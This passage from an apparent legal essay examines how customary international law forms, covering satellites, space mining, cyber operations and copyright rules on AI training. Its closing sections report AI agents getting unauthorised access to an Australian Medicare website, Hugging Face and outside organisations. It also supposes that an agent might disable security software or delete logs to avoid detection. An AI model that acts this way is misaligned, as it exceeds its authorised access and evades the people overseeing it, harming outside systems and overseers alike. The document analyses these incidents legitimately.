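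In 1965, between the declaration and the treaty, the law professor Bin Cheng asked whether the resolutions had already created "instant" customary law. He argued that custom consists only of *opinio juris*, so practice is not strictly necessary. On this view, a rule can exist as soon as states agree that it binds them, and a General Assembly resolution can provide evidence of that agreement.

Cheng concluded that the resolutions did not bind states, though people often cite him as if he had found instant custom in space. In the 1961 text, for example, the Assembly merely commended the principles to states "for their guidance". Cheng thought the ban on appropriating celestial bodies might become custom in time, if states including both superpowers kept to it.

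Mejía-Lemos (2015), in *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later*, argues that the important part of Cheng's theory is its claim that custom needs only a single element, not how fast custom can form, and that the established practice of states does not support that claim. Krivokapić, in *On the Issue of So-Called "Instant" Customs in International Law*, objects that a rule without any practice contradicts the nature of custom.

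In its 2018 commentaries, the United Nations' International Law Commission rejected the idea that customary law can form instantly, including through resolutions. But it noted that custom has sometimes developed rapidly in space law and the law of the sea. It added that practice by relatively few states might be enough if states generally accept it as law and the other states' failure to react shows their acceptance.

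The Commission's account fits the satellite case better than Cheng's. By December 1961 there had been four years of practice and dozens of launches, all by just two states. The other states contributed mainly by staying silent and by voting. Statements by both superpowers also showed their acceptance. In 1963 the United States told the General Assembly that it believed the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, and the Soviet Union undertook to respect them.

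The law on satellite overflight probably developed in stages. In 1957 states were free to fly satellites over other countries because no clear rule prohibited it, much as in the Lotus case. By the end of 1963 there was a strong case that a rule permitted overflight, and the treaty settled the matter for its parties in 1967. On this reading, the change took about six years, which is fast for custom but long enough for a rival to object, build the same technology and change its mind.

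The right to fly satellites over other countries rested on what states openly agreed to, so it is not a clear exception to the view that deployment alone cannot make law. But besides supplying evidence, deployment changed what states had reason to agree to. By the time they voted in 1961, both superpowers had flown satellites over most of the world, and a rule requiring consent would have prohibited what they were already doing. A treaty conference in 1956 might have adopted such a rule, as Norton feared, because the Soviet Union still claimed sovereignty over the sky above it without any upper limit and had no satellites yet.

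### Two later claims in space

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. This geostationary orbit is very useful for communications, but it has room for only a limited number of satellites. On 3 December 1976, in the Bogotá Declaration, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire claimed the parts of the orbit above their territories. They argued that the orbit depended on the Earth's gravity and was therefore a natural resource of the countries below. They also pointed out that nobody had defined outer space.

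The Bogotá Declaration met some of the conditions for new custom better than Sputnik had, because it was public, specific and framed as a legal right. But the United States and others opposed it, operators kept using the orbit without asking for consent, and it never became law. The declaration came nearly a decade after the treaty that banned national appropriation of outer space. It was also harder to copy than Truman's claim to the seabed, which had worked for every country with a coast. Only a few countries lie on the equator, and the rest would have lost access to an orbit they wanted to use.

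The protest may still have had some effect. In 1988 a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, reserved at least one orbital position for every member in certain frequency bands. This gave countries without satellites some protection against early users taking every position, though the equatorial states did not gain ownership.

The dispute over space mining is still open. The Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation of celestial bodies "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", but does not mention material removed from them. In 2015 the United States passed a law giving its citizens ownership of the resources they extract in space, while denying that it was claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed laws of their own.

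In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. The signatories affirmed that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". That December, NASA arranged to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, in one case for $1. NASA openly intended the purchases to set a precedent for private ownership and sale. A lander carrying one supplier's rover crashed in June 2025.

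More than fifty states have signed the Accords, but Russia and China have not. Russia's space agency had already condemned an American order supporting mining as an attempt to expropriate outer space. Sandler (2025) concludes in *Governing Outer Space* that efforts to create custom for space have not produced a single coherent set of norms widely accepted as binding, and that the Accords create no binding commitments. The work plan of a UN working group on space resources runs until 2027.

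The signatories could instead rely on their conduct as subsequent practice under the 1967 treaty, but more than a hundred parties, including Russia and China, would have to agree. States have kept lunar samples for research since 1969 without dispute. This supports a right to remove material but is little evidence about whether commercial mining is lawful.

Mining has so far developed in the opposite order from satellite overflight. In 1957 a satellite was in orbit before anyone had stated a general right of overflight, whereas supporters of mining already have statutes and an international text, though almost no mining has taken place. The Soviet change of position in 1963 suggests watching whether Russia or China starts selling extracted material and relies on the same reading of the treaty.

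### Which AI deployments resemble satellites?

Several conditions favored satellite overflight. The law was unsettled, other governments could observe the practice, it did little visible harm, every state was entitled to copy it, and both rivals wanted it. States also wrote the rule down within a few years. One success isn't enough to tell exactly how much each condition contributed, but the failures suggest that unsettled law and a shared interest mattered more than openness alone. The balloons and the U-2 violated a settled rule, and the equatorial states claimed something that most others had an interest in resisting.

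Satellites went somewhere no state had governed, but most AI operates in places that already have law. An AI system usually runs on a server in one country and affects people, networks or vehicles in another, where rules on sovereignty, property and the use of force apply. An AI-controlled drone in foreign airspace is in the same legal position as a U-2, even if its software is new.

AI is also harder to observe than a satellite. Governments could track Sputnik's orbit and listen to its radio signal. They can see a drone but often can't tell whether software or a person is choosing where it goes, so they may not know what practice they are supposed to accept.

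Another difference is that most countries lost nothing when a satellite passed overhead, and many could expect better weather forecasts and communications later. A foreign AI agent that enters a state's networks harms that state immediately, which gives it a reason to protest even if it hopes to own a similar agent one day.

The closest match is probably AI that analyses satellite images. It uses images states already collect lawfully, it needs no access to the country below, and rival powers all want to use it. But for the same reasons, it hardly needs a new rule. Governments might still object to particular uses, as the Soviet Union did in 1962. They might, for example, object to software that tracks named individuals across a foreign country.

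Norland's patrol boats fall somewhere in between. They sail on the high seas, where every state has freedom of navigation, and other navies can see them and build their own. If Norland's main rival builds them too, the two may come to defend each other's right to operate them, as the superpowers did with satellites. The shipping states would be harder to win over than countries without rockets were in 1961. Those countries could vote for free space without giving up much, but a shipping state without patrol boats would be voting to let others follow its ships.

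Whether rivals share an interest is easier to observe in advance than most of these conditions. LeMay dropped the idea of a protest because the United States wanted to do the same thing itself. A permissive rule has a realistic chance if a leading AI power discovers a rival's system operating against its interests and openly defends the rival's right to use it. If it protests while secretly building the same system, the U-2 is the better precedent.

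## What two decades of cyber operations have settled

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital, Tallinn. Over the next three weeks, floods of junk traffic knocked Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites offline. Many Estonians blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Governments have since broken into foreign networks many times, copying millions of personnel files, wiping company computers and cutting off electricity. These operations have created little international law despite their frequency, because frequent practice alone is not enough to make law.

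Cyber operations are a harder case than satellites. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, but a government that enters a foreign network usually hides the intrusion and denies it if the victim finds out. Victims often keep quiet too, and when they complain, they seldom mention law.

### What secrecy does to practice

Other states must know of a practice before it can count towards custom. With a cyber operation, they may not know that anything happened, who did it, or what legal right the attacker believes it has.

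Sometimes a state does not know that it has been attacked. When centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site began spinning out of control, Iran could not tell at first whether its own staff were to blame, according to *The Sound of Silence* (Sander, 2019). The cause was Stuxnet, a malicious program built to damage the machines. Iran could hardly protest an attack it had not yet recognized, so its early silence cannot be read as acceptance.

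A victim may also recognise an attack without publicly blaming anyone. From 2012 onwards, malware called Shamoon erased hard drives at companies and public bodies in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Many people suspected Iran, but when Sander wrote, neither government had publicly blamed any state. An operation is hard to count as state practice if nobody can say which state carried it out.

Leaks and indictments can reveal the attacker years later and turn a secret operation into known practice, but they can't supply a legal justification that the attacker never gave. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that President Barack Obama had sped up the cyberattacks on Iran. Other governments then knew much more about what had happened, but still had no American legal claim to accept or reject. The drone strikes in Pakistan had the same problem.

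### Eleven operations

In 2013, experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn published the *Tallinn Manual*, which sets out their view of how existing law governs cyber warfare. A second edition in 2017 added peacetime operations. The manual is not legally binding, but it gave researchers a benchmark for assessing governments.

In 2018, two Israeli lawyers, Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, studied eleven operations to see whether the states involved had used the manual's rules, or any law at all. The operations included attacks on American banks, the Shamoon attacks, the theft of US government personnel files, and the 2016 hack of the US Democratic National Committee.

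Efrony and Shany found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules. They also found that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty, and that the growing need to coordinate responses to attacks might make governments view the rules more favorably.

Johns's *War Without Words* summarises three strategies governments used to avoid committing themselves. States treated the law as optional and invoked it only when they chose. They followed one set of rules for operations they acknowledged and another for those they did not. They also graded hostile operations by seriousness and responded only to some. The strategies overlap, and a government can use all of them in one dispute.

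The attack on Sony Pictures is a good example because the public record is unusually full. In June 2014 North Korea threatened the United States over *The Interview*, a comedy in which American agents kill the North Korean leader. That November a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony's network. The group's malware did tens of millions of dollars of damage, and the group published stolen emails. In December the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. Some security specialists thought the FBI had reached its conclusion too quickly.

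The American response was firm but legally vague. Secretary of State John Kerry accused North Korea of "flagrant disregard for international norms", while Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", a term with no clear legal meaning. North Korea's internet connection failed around Christmas 2014, and many people believe the United States was responsible. In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on ten people and three organisations linked to the North Korean government, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer.

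The case contributed very little to custom. North Korea claimed no right to attack a film company, so there was no claim for other states to accept. The United States objected publicly but did not say which rule North Korea had broken.

It didn't need to, because a state can generally impose sanctions of this kind without proving a breach of international law. But if the United States cut off North Korea's internet, its best defence would have been that this was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop its own breach. It would then have had to name the rule that North Korea had broken, and the same rule would have restricted American operations. This is a more likely reason for the legal silence than any belief that the attack was lawful.

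Governments later became somewhat bolder. In 2017 the WannaCry malware locked hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea, and four other governments endorsed the American assessment. A British minister added that international law applies online, but did not say that the attack had broken it. In October 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called a series of Russian operations a "flagrant violation of international law". Sander points out that the governments that exposed these operations still did not say which rules Russia had violated.

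The eleven cases are not a fair sample of what governments do, because they include only operations that became public, and at least five of them had targets in the United States. In a reply to Efrony and Shany, the scholar Lianne Boer also objected that they had tested states' conduct against a text that claimed to state the law on a particular date, so they were almost bound to find a gap. Her criticism of their verdict on the manual is fair, but it doesn't explain why victims also avoided other legal arguments.

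Kubo Mačák argued convincingly that the countries best able to carry out cyberattacks are also among the most exposed to them, so they want the law to restrain their enemies without restraining themselves. Nicholas Tsagourias thought that states had already agreed on principles for cyberspace and would work out detailed rules as their interests converged.

### Why spying needs separate treatment

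A government can break into a network to steal information or do damage. Sander calls an operation espionage if it acquires information without destroying anything, and an attack if it alters, disrupts or destroys systems or data. He puts propaganda and other attempts to influence people online in a third category. A single operation can fall into more than one category, as when hackers steal a political party's emails and then publish them to sway voters.

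States react very differently to spying. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken background-check files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Officials privately blamed China, but Obama avoided doing so in public. His intelligence director, James Clapper, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and admitted that the United States would have done the same. General LeMay had reacted similarly to Sputnik.

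Congressman Adam Schiff gave another reason for restraint, warning that the United States would undermine its campaign against economic theft if it blurred the line between ordinary spying and stealing business secrets. That September, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. This was a political promise, and it did not cover ordinary spying.

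Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who directed the *Tallinn Manual*, argues that remote data theft is so common, and condemnation of it on legal grounds so limited, that it is "implausible" to call these operations violations of sovereignty. *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, quotes his argument.

The Leiden post rejects the inference from silence. Governments usually neither confirm nor deny their spying, so they do not claim a right to do it. Their victims may not know about it. The post also doubts that states have to object when others are spied on, because espionage is unlikely to break a rule owed to the whole international community, like the bans on genocide and slavery.

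This reply is strong for undiscovered spying but weaker for a theft like the one in 2015, which was front-page news. The Leiden post acknowledges that a victim would be expected to protest and that its silence could count as acceptance. But the victim may stay silent because it wants to keep spying on the other side. The International Court of Justice found this kind of self-interested tolerance insufficient in the 1950 asylum case.

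Much of the disagreement is over which side has the burden of proof. The Leiden post assumes that spying breaks an existing rule, so a lawyer who defends it must prove an exception, and there is barely any evidence that states accept one as law. But Schmitt's argument also works if no rule ever covered remote theft. Those who call it unlawful would then have to prove a prohibition, and states' muted legal protests would count against them. Schmitt is right that the evidence for a specific ban is thin, but that does not prove a right to spy, as the Leiden post points out. Choosing between them depends on whether sovereignty already forbids unauthorised access.

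### The dispute over sovereignty

No government denies that sovereignty matters online. Governments disagree about whether violating another state's sovereignty breaks international law by itself, or only when the act also breaks a more specific rule, such as the bans on force and intervention.

The ban on intervention leaves a large gap because it covers only coercive acts, roughly those that compel a state's choice on something it is entitled to decide for itself. Suppose a foreign intelligence service disables a country's land registry for a week and demands nothing. It has probably not used force, and it may not have coerced anyone. If sovereignty is a rule, the service has broken it by interfering with a government function. If not, the operation may be lawful. Ido Kilovaty, whom Johns also discusses, would close the gap by no longer treating coercion as the central test.

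Britain took the most permissive position in May 2018. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in a speech that he could not derive a specific prohibition on cyber operations, beyond the ban on intervention, from the general principle of sovereignty. This follows the logic of the Lotus case.

American military lawyers had already moved towards a similar view. In 1999 the Defense Department's legal office thought states might well come to regard an unauthorised intrusion as a violation of sovereignty, perhaps even as equivalent to physical trespass. By January 2017 the department's top lawyer had circulated a memorandum that was hard to reconcile with that approach. The United States had acquired far greater cyber capabilities in the meantime, though that may not be why its lawyers changed their minds.

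In September 2019 the French defence ministry took nearly the opposite position, saying that a state could violate French sovereignty by penetrating French systems without authorisation or by causing effects on French territory through digital means. On this view, the attack on the land registry would be unlawful, and a break-in that damaged nothing might be too.

Most governments that have since addressed the question agree with France that sovereignty is a rule, but they disagree about what violates it. New Zealand said in 2020 that some intrusions are lawful even if they cause effects in another country. Canada wrote in 2022 that neither negligible effects nor cyber espionage violates sovereignty. The African Union, however, said in 2024 that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state's territory is unlawful. The United States has said that remote operations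 are not automatically unlawful but that some may be, even without force or intervention.

Britain repeated its position in 2022 and seems to be the only state that has plainly rejected the rule. If a new customary rule were still forming, Britain might be exempt from it as a persistent objector, because its objection has been clear, public and consistent. But most supporters of the rule believe they are applying an old one to new tools, and if they are right, Britain objected much too late to be exempt.

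The customary rule against exercising power on foreign soil grew out of cases involving police, troops and aircraft, and scholars disagree about how to decide whether it also covers remote access to computers. One group would interpret the rule according to its purpose, which suggests that it does. Others insist on examining the practice behind the rule and asking what states accepted. The second method fits the International Law Commission's conclusions better, but it doesn't automatically favour Britain, because states that say in legal terms that the rule covers computers are providing new evidence of what they accept.

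The strict African position also undermines Schmitt's argument, at least as a description of the law today. He relied on the near absence of legal condemnation, but the African Union's 55 members have now jointly condemned unauthorised access in general, not in response to a particular theft. It is still unclear whether they will hold one another, or the major powers, to that standard when they discover spies in their networks.

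### The record at the United Nations

Governments have agreed on more at the United Nations than their behaviour after attacks suggests. In 2013 a group of government experts agreed that international law applies to states' use of information technology. In 2015 a larger group recommended eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. For example, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations, and should not attack the emergency teams that respond to such operations.

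The norm against damaging critical infrastructure is less helpful than it looks because it covers only activity contrary to states' obligations under international law and does not define those obligations. The experts wrote that the norms do not prohibit conduct that international law otherwise allows, so following them does little to create customary international law. Mačák saw the norms as part of a trend away from traditional lawmaking.

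The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about self-defence and countermeasures. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies, a new expert group and a working group open to every member state. Both reached agreement in 2021, and a second open working group followed.

That working group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The report reaffirmed that international law applies and kept the voluntary norms. It also created a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, which began organising its work in March 2026. The forum is open to all UN members and works by consensus, which protects states from being outvoted but also lets any one of them block an agreed statement of the law. It is not a court and cannot decide who carried out an attack.

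Outside these meetings, national or regional position papers now cover more than 100 states. A few years ago, most detailed statements came from Western governments and almost none from Africa, so the evidence is now much more representative. But two regional texts, from the African Union and the European Union, cover most of these states, and many member states have never explained how they would apply their union's common position to an actual operation.

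The papers are still better evidence of legal belief than most of what governments say after an attack. They are public and use legal language, and states write them knowing that others may quote them later. Their weakness is that they describe hypothetical operations, while the real ones remain mostly secret.

### What states have and have not agreed

States have accepted that existing international law governs cyber operations, so a government can no longer credibly argue that no law applies to a network merely because no treaty mentions it. This matters for AI because states agreed to this without first writing a special rule for each new technique.

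Governments have agreed on much less about how the law applies. They have not settled how much damage violates sovereignty, whether access alone does, or when disruption becomes coercive. Sander warns against treating every silence on these points as a failure. Governments sometimes have good reasons to avoid legal language. For example, a broad rule against foreign propaganda could help repressive states justify censorship. That is a reason to want fewer rules on some subjects, but it also means that silence is weak evidence of what governments think the law is.

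Two decades of cyber operations have not given states a general licence to disrupt foreign networks. Attackers have mostly denied their operations, and victims have increasingly called them unlawful. Even Britain, which denies that a separate rule of sovereignty prohibits such disruption, accepts that the bans on force and intervention still apply. It condemned Russian operations five months after Wright's speech, so it evidently thought some of them were illegal on grounds other than sovereignty, but it did not explain why.

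For espionage, the result is closer to the freedom described in the Lotus case. Many states probably think international law does not forbid remote spying in itself, though the African Union disagrees. But hardly anyone claims that the victim must tolerate it, and a country that finds foreign spies in its network may throw them out and prosecute them.

The most useful new evidence would be a government admitting to a disruptive peacetime cyber operation and defending it as lawful. Victim states could also help by naming the rule they think the attacker broke. If many of them cited sovereignty for the same kinds of damage, and the accused states disputed the facts but not the rule, it would gradually become clear what damage counts as a violation of sovereignty.

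The Global Mechanism could speed this up without negotiating a treaty. Its members could take a few hypothetical cases, such as copying a ministry's staff files or shutting down a port for an hour, and record whether they consider each one lawful. They would probably struggle to agree on the staff files, but governments would still learn more from agreement on the port than from another statement that international law applies.

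### Using AI in secret

An AI agent can enter a network, search for useful files and copy them without a person directing each step. An agent acting for a state raises the same legal questions as a human hacker. A state that uses such agents secretly does not help to create a right to use them. Intrusions by companies' own AI agents also raise the question of whether any government is responsible for them.

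As with spy satellites, a state can seek legal acceptance without revealing its technology. A government could claim that international law permits AI agents to collect intelligence from foreign networks, without saying which networks its own agents have entered. It would then have to accept the same claim from its rivals, and few governments seem ready to do that.

AI also makes it harder to keep spying separate from disruption. An agent sent only to copy files might switch off security software or delete logs to avoid detection, or it might crash an old server that a hospital depends on. The government would then have planned an operation that Canada considers lawful but carried out one that most states might consider a violation of sovereignty. Because the agent chooses some of its own methods, its instructions alone will not show which kind of operation took place.

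Norland has a similar problem with its patrol boats. If the boats secretly copy cargo records for intelligence, Norland can at least argue that states generally tolerate spying. But if it then uses the records to decide which ships to stop, and claims over the radio that it has a right to search them, it is policing other countries' ships. Tolerance of spying does not cover that, no matter how many records Norland has already copied.

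## Whether companies' conduct counts: web scraping and AI agents

Norland's patrol boats belong to its government, but private companies do most of the new work in AI. Developers have scraped, or automatically copied, much of the public web to train language models, usually without asking permission, and for years few governments objected. If openly repeating a practice were enough to make law, scraping would be one of the best candidates.

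A company's deployment of frontier AI isn't enough to create binding international law, because companies can't make customary law. The United Nations' International Law Commission lists transnational corporations among the actors whose conduct does not create or express customary law. A company's conduct matters only to the extent that states have endorsed or reacted to it.

The Commission does, however, count a government's commercial activities and its guidance to private businesses as state practice. A ministry that trains its own model on scraped pages therefore contributes to state practice, while a company doing the same does not. A company's conduct also counts as the state's when the company is using governmental powers that national law gives it. If Norland's law authorised a private firm to inspect foreign ships, the inspections would be Norland's conduct, but they would not be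 if the firm only followed ships to sell information to insurers.

### How governments have responded to scraping

Companies can still influence custom indirectly. When developers copy the web and authors and publishers complain, legislatures, courts and regulators have to decide what to allow, and those decisions are state practice. A lower court's judgment also counts, although the Commission expects higher courts' judgments to carry more weight.

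Many countries treat AI training as text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of text or data. They disagree about whether a business may copy without permission and whether the owner can refuse.

| Place | Source of the rule | May a business copy works to train AI without permission? | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Statute in force since 2019 | Yes, unless this unreasonably harms the owner | No |
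| Singapore | Statute in force since 2021 | Yes, with lawful access to the works | No, not even by contract |
| European Union | Directive of 2019 | Yes, with lawful access to the works | Yes, by reserving the right |
| United States | Court rulings on fair use | Sometimes | Only by suing |
| Britain | Statutory exception of 2014 | No, the exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes |
| Australia | No exception for mining | No | Yes |

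Japan's exception is the broadest. It allows a work to be used for any purpose other than letting people enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, on the theory that a machine looking for patterns does not read as a person does. But in 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs advised that the exception does not cover copying intended to make a model reproduce the creative expression in its training material. This guidance is also state practice, and it makes Japan's position less permissive than the statute alone suggests.

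The EU's top court has its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google over answers that the Gemini chatbot gave using its articles. The court's adviser delivered his view, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He answered them anyway, reserving the right to refine his views. He thought training involves copying protected works but that the text and data mining exception covers it.

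Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. He thought they could violate press publishers' rights, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled.

American courts apply fair use, a flexible defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic could train on books, but not that it could keep pirated copies in a permanent library. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of lost sales, but warned that such training would often be illegal.

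The first American appeal court to consider the question ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had used material derived from Westlaw's summaries of legal points to build a competing search tool, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that copyright protected the summaries and that ROSS had infringed it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) strongly criticises the first of these findings. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case". ROSS's tool found passages in judgments and did not write text, so the ruling does not settle how the law treats chatbots.

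British and German judges disagreed in November 2025 about what a trained model contains. In London, Getty Images dropped its main complaint about the training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge then rejected the claim that the model was an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover this. The rulings may differ partly because the Munich court had evidence that the models reproduced the lyrics almost word for word. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court found that a non-profit group had lawfully copied pictures to assemble a training dataset.

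### Do the responses add up to a rule?

These responses are far from virtually uniform. Japan, Singapore and the EU all have copyright exceptions that let businesses copy works to train AI, so a lawyer arguing for a customary freedom to train would start with them. But the EU lets copyright owners refuse, and Japan and Singapore do not. Australia's government said in October 2025 that it would not adopt such an exception.

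American practice is also divided. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that some commercial training would fall outside fair use. Two months later President Donald Trump said that developers could not be expected to pay for every article they used. The Commission allows a state's practice to be given less weight when its branches disagree, so US practice currently carries rather little weight, even though the country has the most AI developers.

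Counting rulings for and against "AI training" would also combine cases that raise different questions, such as those about a search tool built from a competitor's summaries, a picture dataset and a model that reproduces lyrics. The Commission, following the Lotus judgment, looks for precedents that closely resemble one another, and there are too few cases of each kind to show a general practice.

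None of the laws or judgments compared here depends on a customary right to scrape. The courts applied national copyright statutes or EU law. Japan does not need such a right either, because its exception governs copying in Japan, and other countries can still forbid the same copying within their own borders.

The EU comes closer to making a claim that affects other states. Its AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright owners' reservations, and according to the preamble this should apply wherever the training took place. A company could therefore copy works lawfully in Singapore and still have to satisfy European rules before selling the model in France. If other governments accepted or opposed this, their reactions would be evidence about how far a state may regulate training abroad, but would not establish a right to train.

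### Privacy regulators agree more

The response to scraping of personal data has been more consistent. In August 2023 twelve data protection authorities, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada, Mexico and Morocco, said in a joint statement that personal information remains subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions even when anyone can read it online, and that social media companies have to protect it from unlawful scraping. In October 2024 sixteen authorities signed a follow-up that also addressed companies using personal information to train language models.

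Given these statements, a developer cannot plausibly argue that governments knew about the scraping of personal data and accepted it by staying silent. But the statements of sixteen authorities do not amount to a general practice, and the authorities were explaining national privacy laws, not an international obligation. Many of them are also independent of the ministries that represent their countries abroad.

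International law did come up in a British case about Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs of faces. Britain's privacy regulator fined it in 2022. Clearview replied that its customers were police and security agencies outside Britain. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, partly on the ground that one government should not try to control another's activities. An appeal tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. Its ruling suggests that a company does not share a foreign state's protection just by selling to it. This is still only one country's practice, but unlike the copyright rulings, it concerns a legal relationship between states.

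### The three-step test

The international limits on copyright exceptions come from treaties. The Berne Convention of 1886, which has more than 180 parties, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copying of their works. Since a 1967 revision, it has allowed countries to make exceptions to this right on three conditions, which lawyers call the three-step test. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, applies much the same test to all the rights it protects.

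An exception must meet all three conditions:

1. It covers only "certain special cases".
2. It does not conflict with a "normal exploitation" of the work.
3. It does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

The leading interpretation comes from a June 2000 WTO panel ruling on an American law that let most bars and restaurants, and many shops, play broadcast music without paying the composers. The Europeans had complained about the law, and the panel ruled largely in their favour. It held that a special case has to be clearly defined and narrow. It thought an exception conflicts with normal exploitation if the free use competes with the ways owners ordinarily make money from the work, and that prejudice becomes unreasonable if the exception causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income.

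AI training is hard to judge by this standard. Supporters can argue that an exception for analysis is a special case because it covers one kind of use and nobody reads the copies. Opponents can answer that the exception covers nearly everything ever published and serves one of the world's largest industries.

The second condition is harder still. Several news publishers now sell AI developers licences to train on their archives. If such sales are a normal way of earning money from an article, an exception that makes them unnecessary probably conflicts with normal exploitation. But developers have less reason to buy licences where the law lets them copy for free, so the law helps determine what becomes normal. Although company conduct is not state practice, it matters here because every licence a developer signs is evidence that a market exists.

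A model's output may also replace the works it learned from. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that this substitution affects the normal exploitation of the originals and bears on the three-step test. Szpunar found that copying for training neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor causes unreasonable prejudice. The two positions are easier to reconcile if, like Szpunar, we treat training and answering as separate acts. A newspaper may lose readers if a chatbot tells them what it reported, but it does not lose them because a company copied it onto a server.

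### Why treaty practice is the likelier route

If national responses to scraping ever produce international law, they will probably do so as subsequent practice under Berne and TRIPS. Almost every country that legislates on the subject already belongs to one or both. When Japan drafts a copyright exception, it is presumably trying to stay within those treaties. The judges in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases discounted this kind of conduct as evidence of custom, but it is the kind of evidence a court needs to interpret a treaty.

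The treaties do not define "special" or "normal", which leaves both words open to interpretation. TRIPS requires members to notify a council of all WTO members about their intellectual property laws. Other governments therefore cannot easily claim they never heard of a new exception, so their silence about it is more meaningful than silence about an unannounced deployment.

Differences between national laws are also a smaller obstacle here than they are for custom. Australia has refused to adopt an exception, but that refusal is not a claim that Japan's exception breaches the treaties. A government can reject a policy at home and still think the treaties allow other countries to adopt it. The relevant question is what governments believe the three-step test permits, and few have told each other their views.

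That is also the main difficulty, because subsequent practice has to show that the parties agree, and TRIPS has more than 160 parties. The 2000 panel took national laws as confirmation that countries may make minor exceptions, but expressly declined to say whether those laws amounted to subsequent practice. A country that dislikes a foreign exception may also stay silent because it doesn't think a complaint is worth the money. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeal body has not had enough members to hear cases, so a government that loses can stall the result by appealing.

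Practice by only some of the parties can help a court choose between plausible readings, though it has less weight than an agreement among all of them. It can't easily change the test. After losing the music case, the United States paid the Europeans $3.3 million to cover three years and left its law in place. This did not make the exemption lawful, just as repeated breaches do not create custom.

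### An AI agent in a government portal

When a government decides how to treat web scraping, it is responding to something companies intend to do. But an AI agent can also do something its developer says it never intended, in a country where the developer has no business.

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was using it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI wrote to the agency responsible on 10 September,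 using an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. Investigators did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026). Xinhua reports in *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) that his deputy, Richard Marles, called OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable but its effects "relatively minor". A taskforce would examine whether anyone had broken Australian law.

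In November the Australian government accepted all eighteen recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a new offence for developers that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

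The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after other incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

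### A rebuke to a company is not a protest

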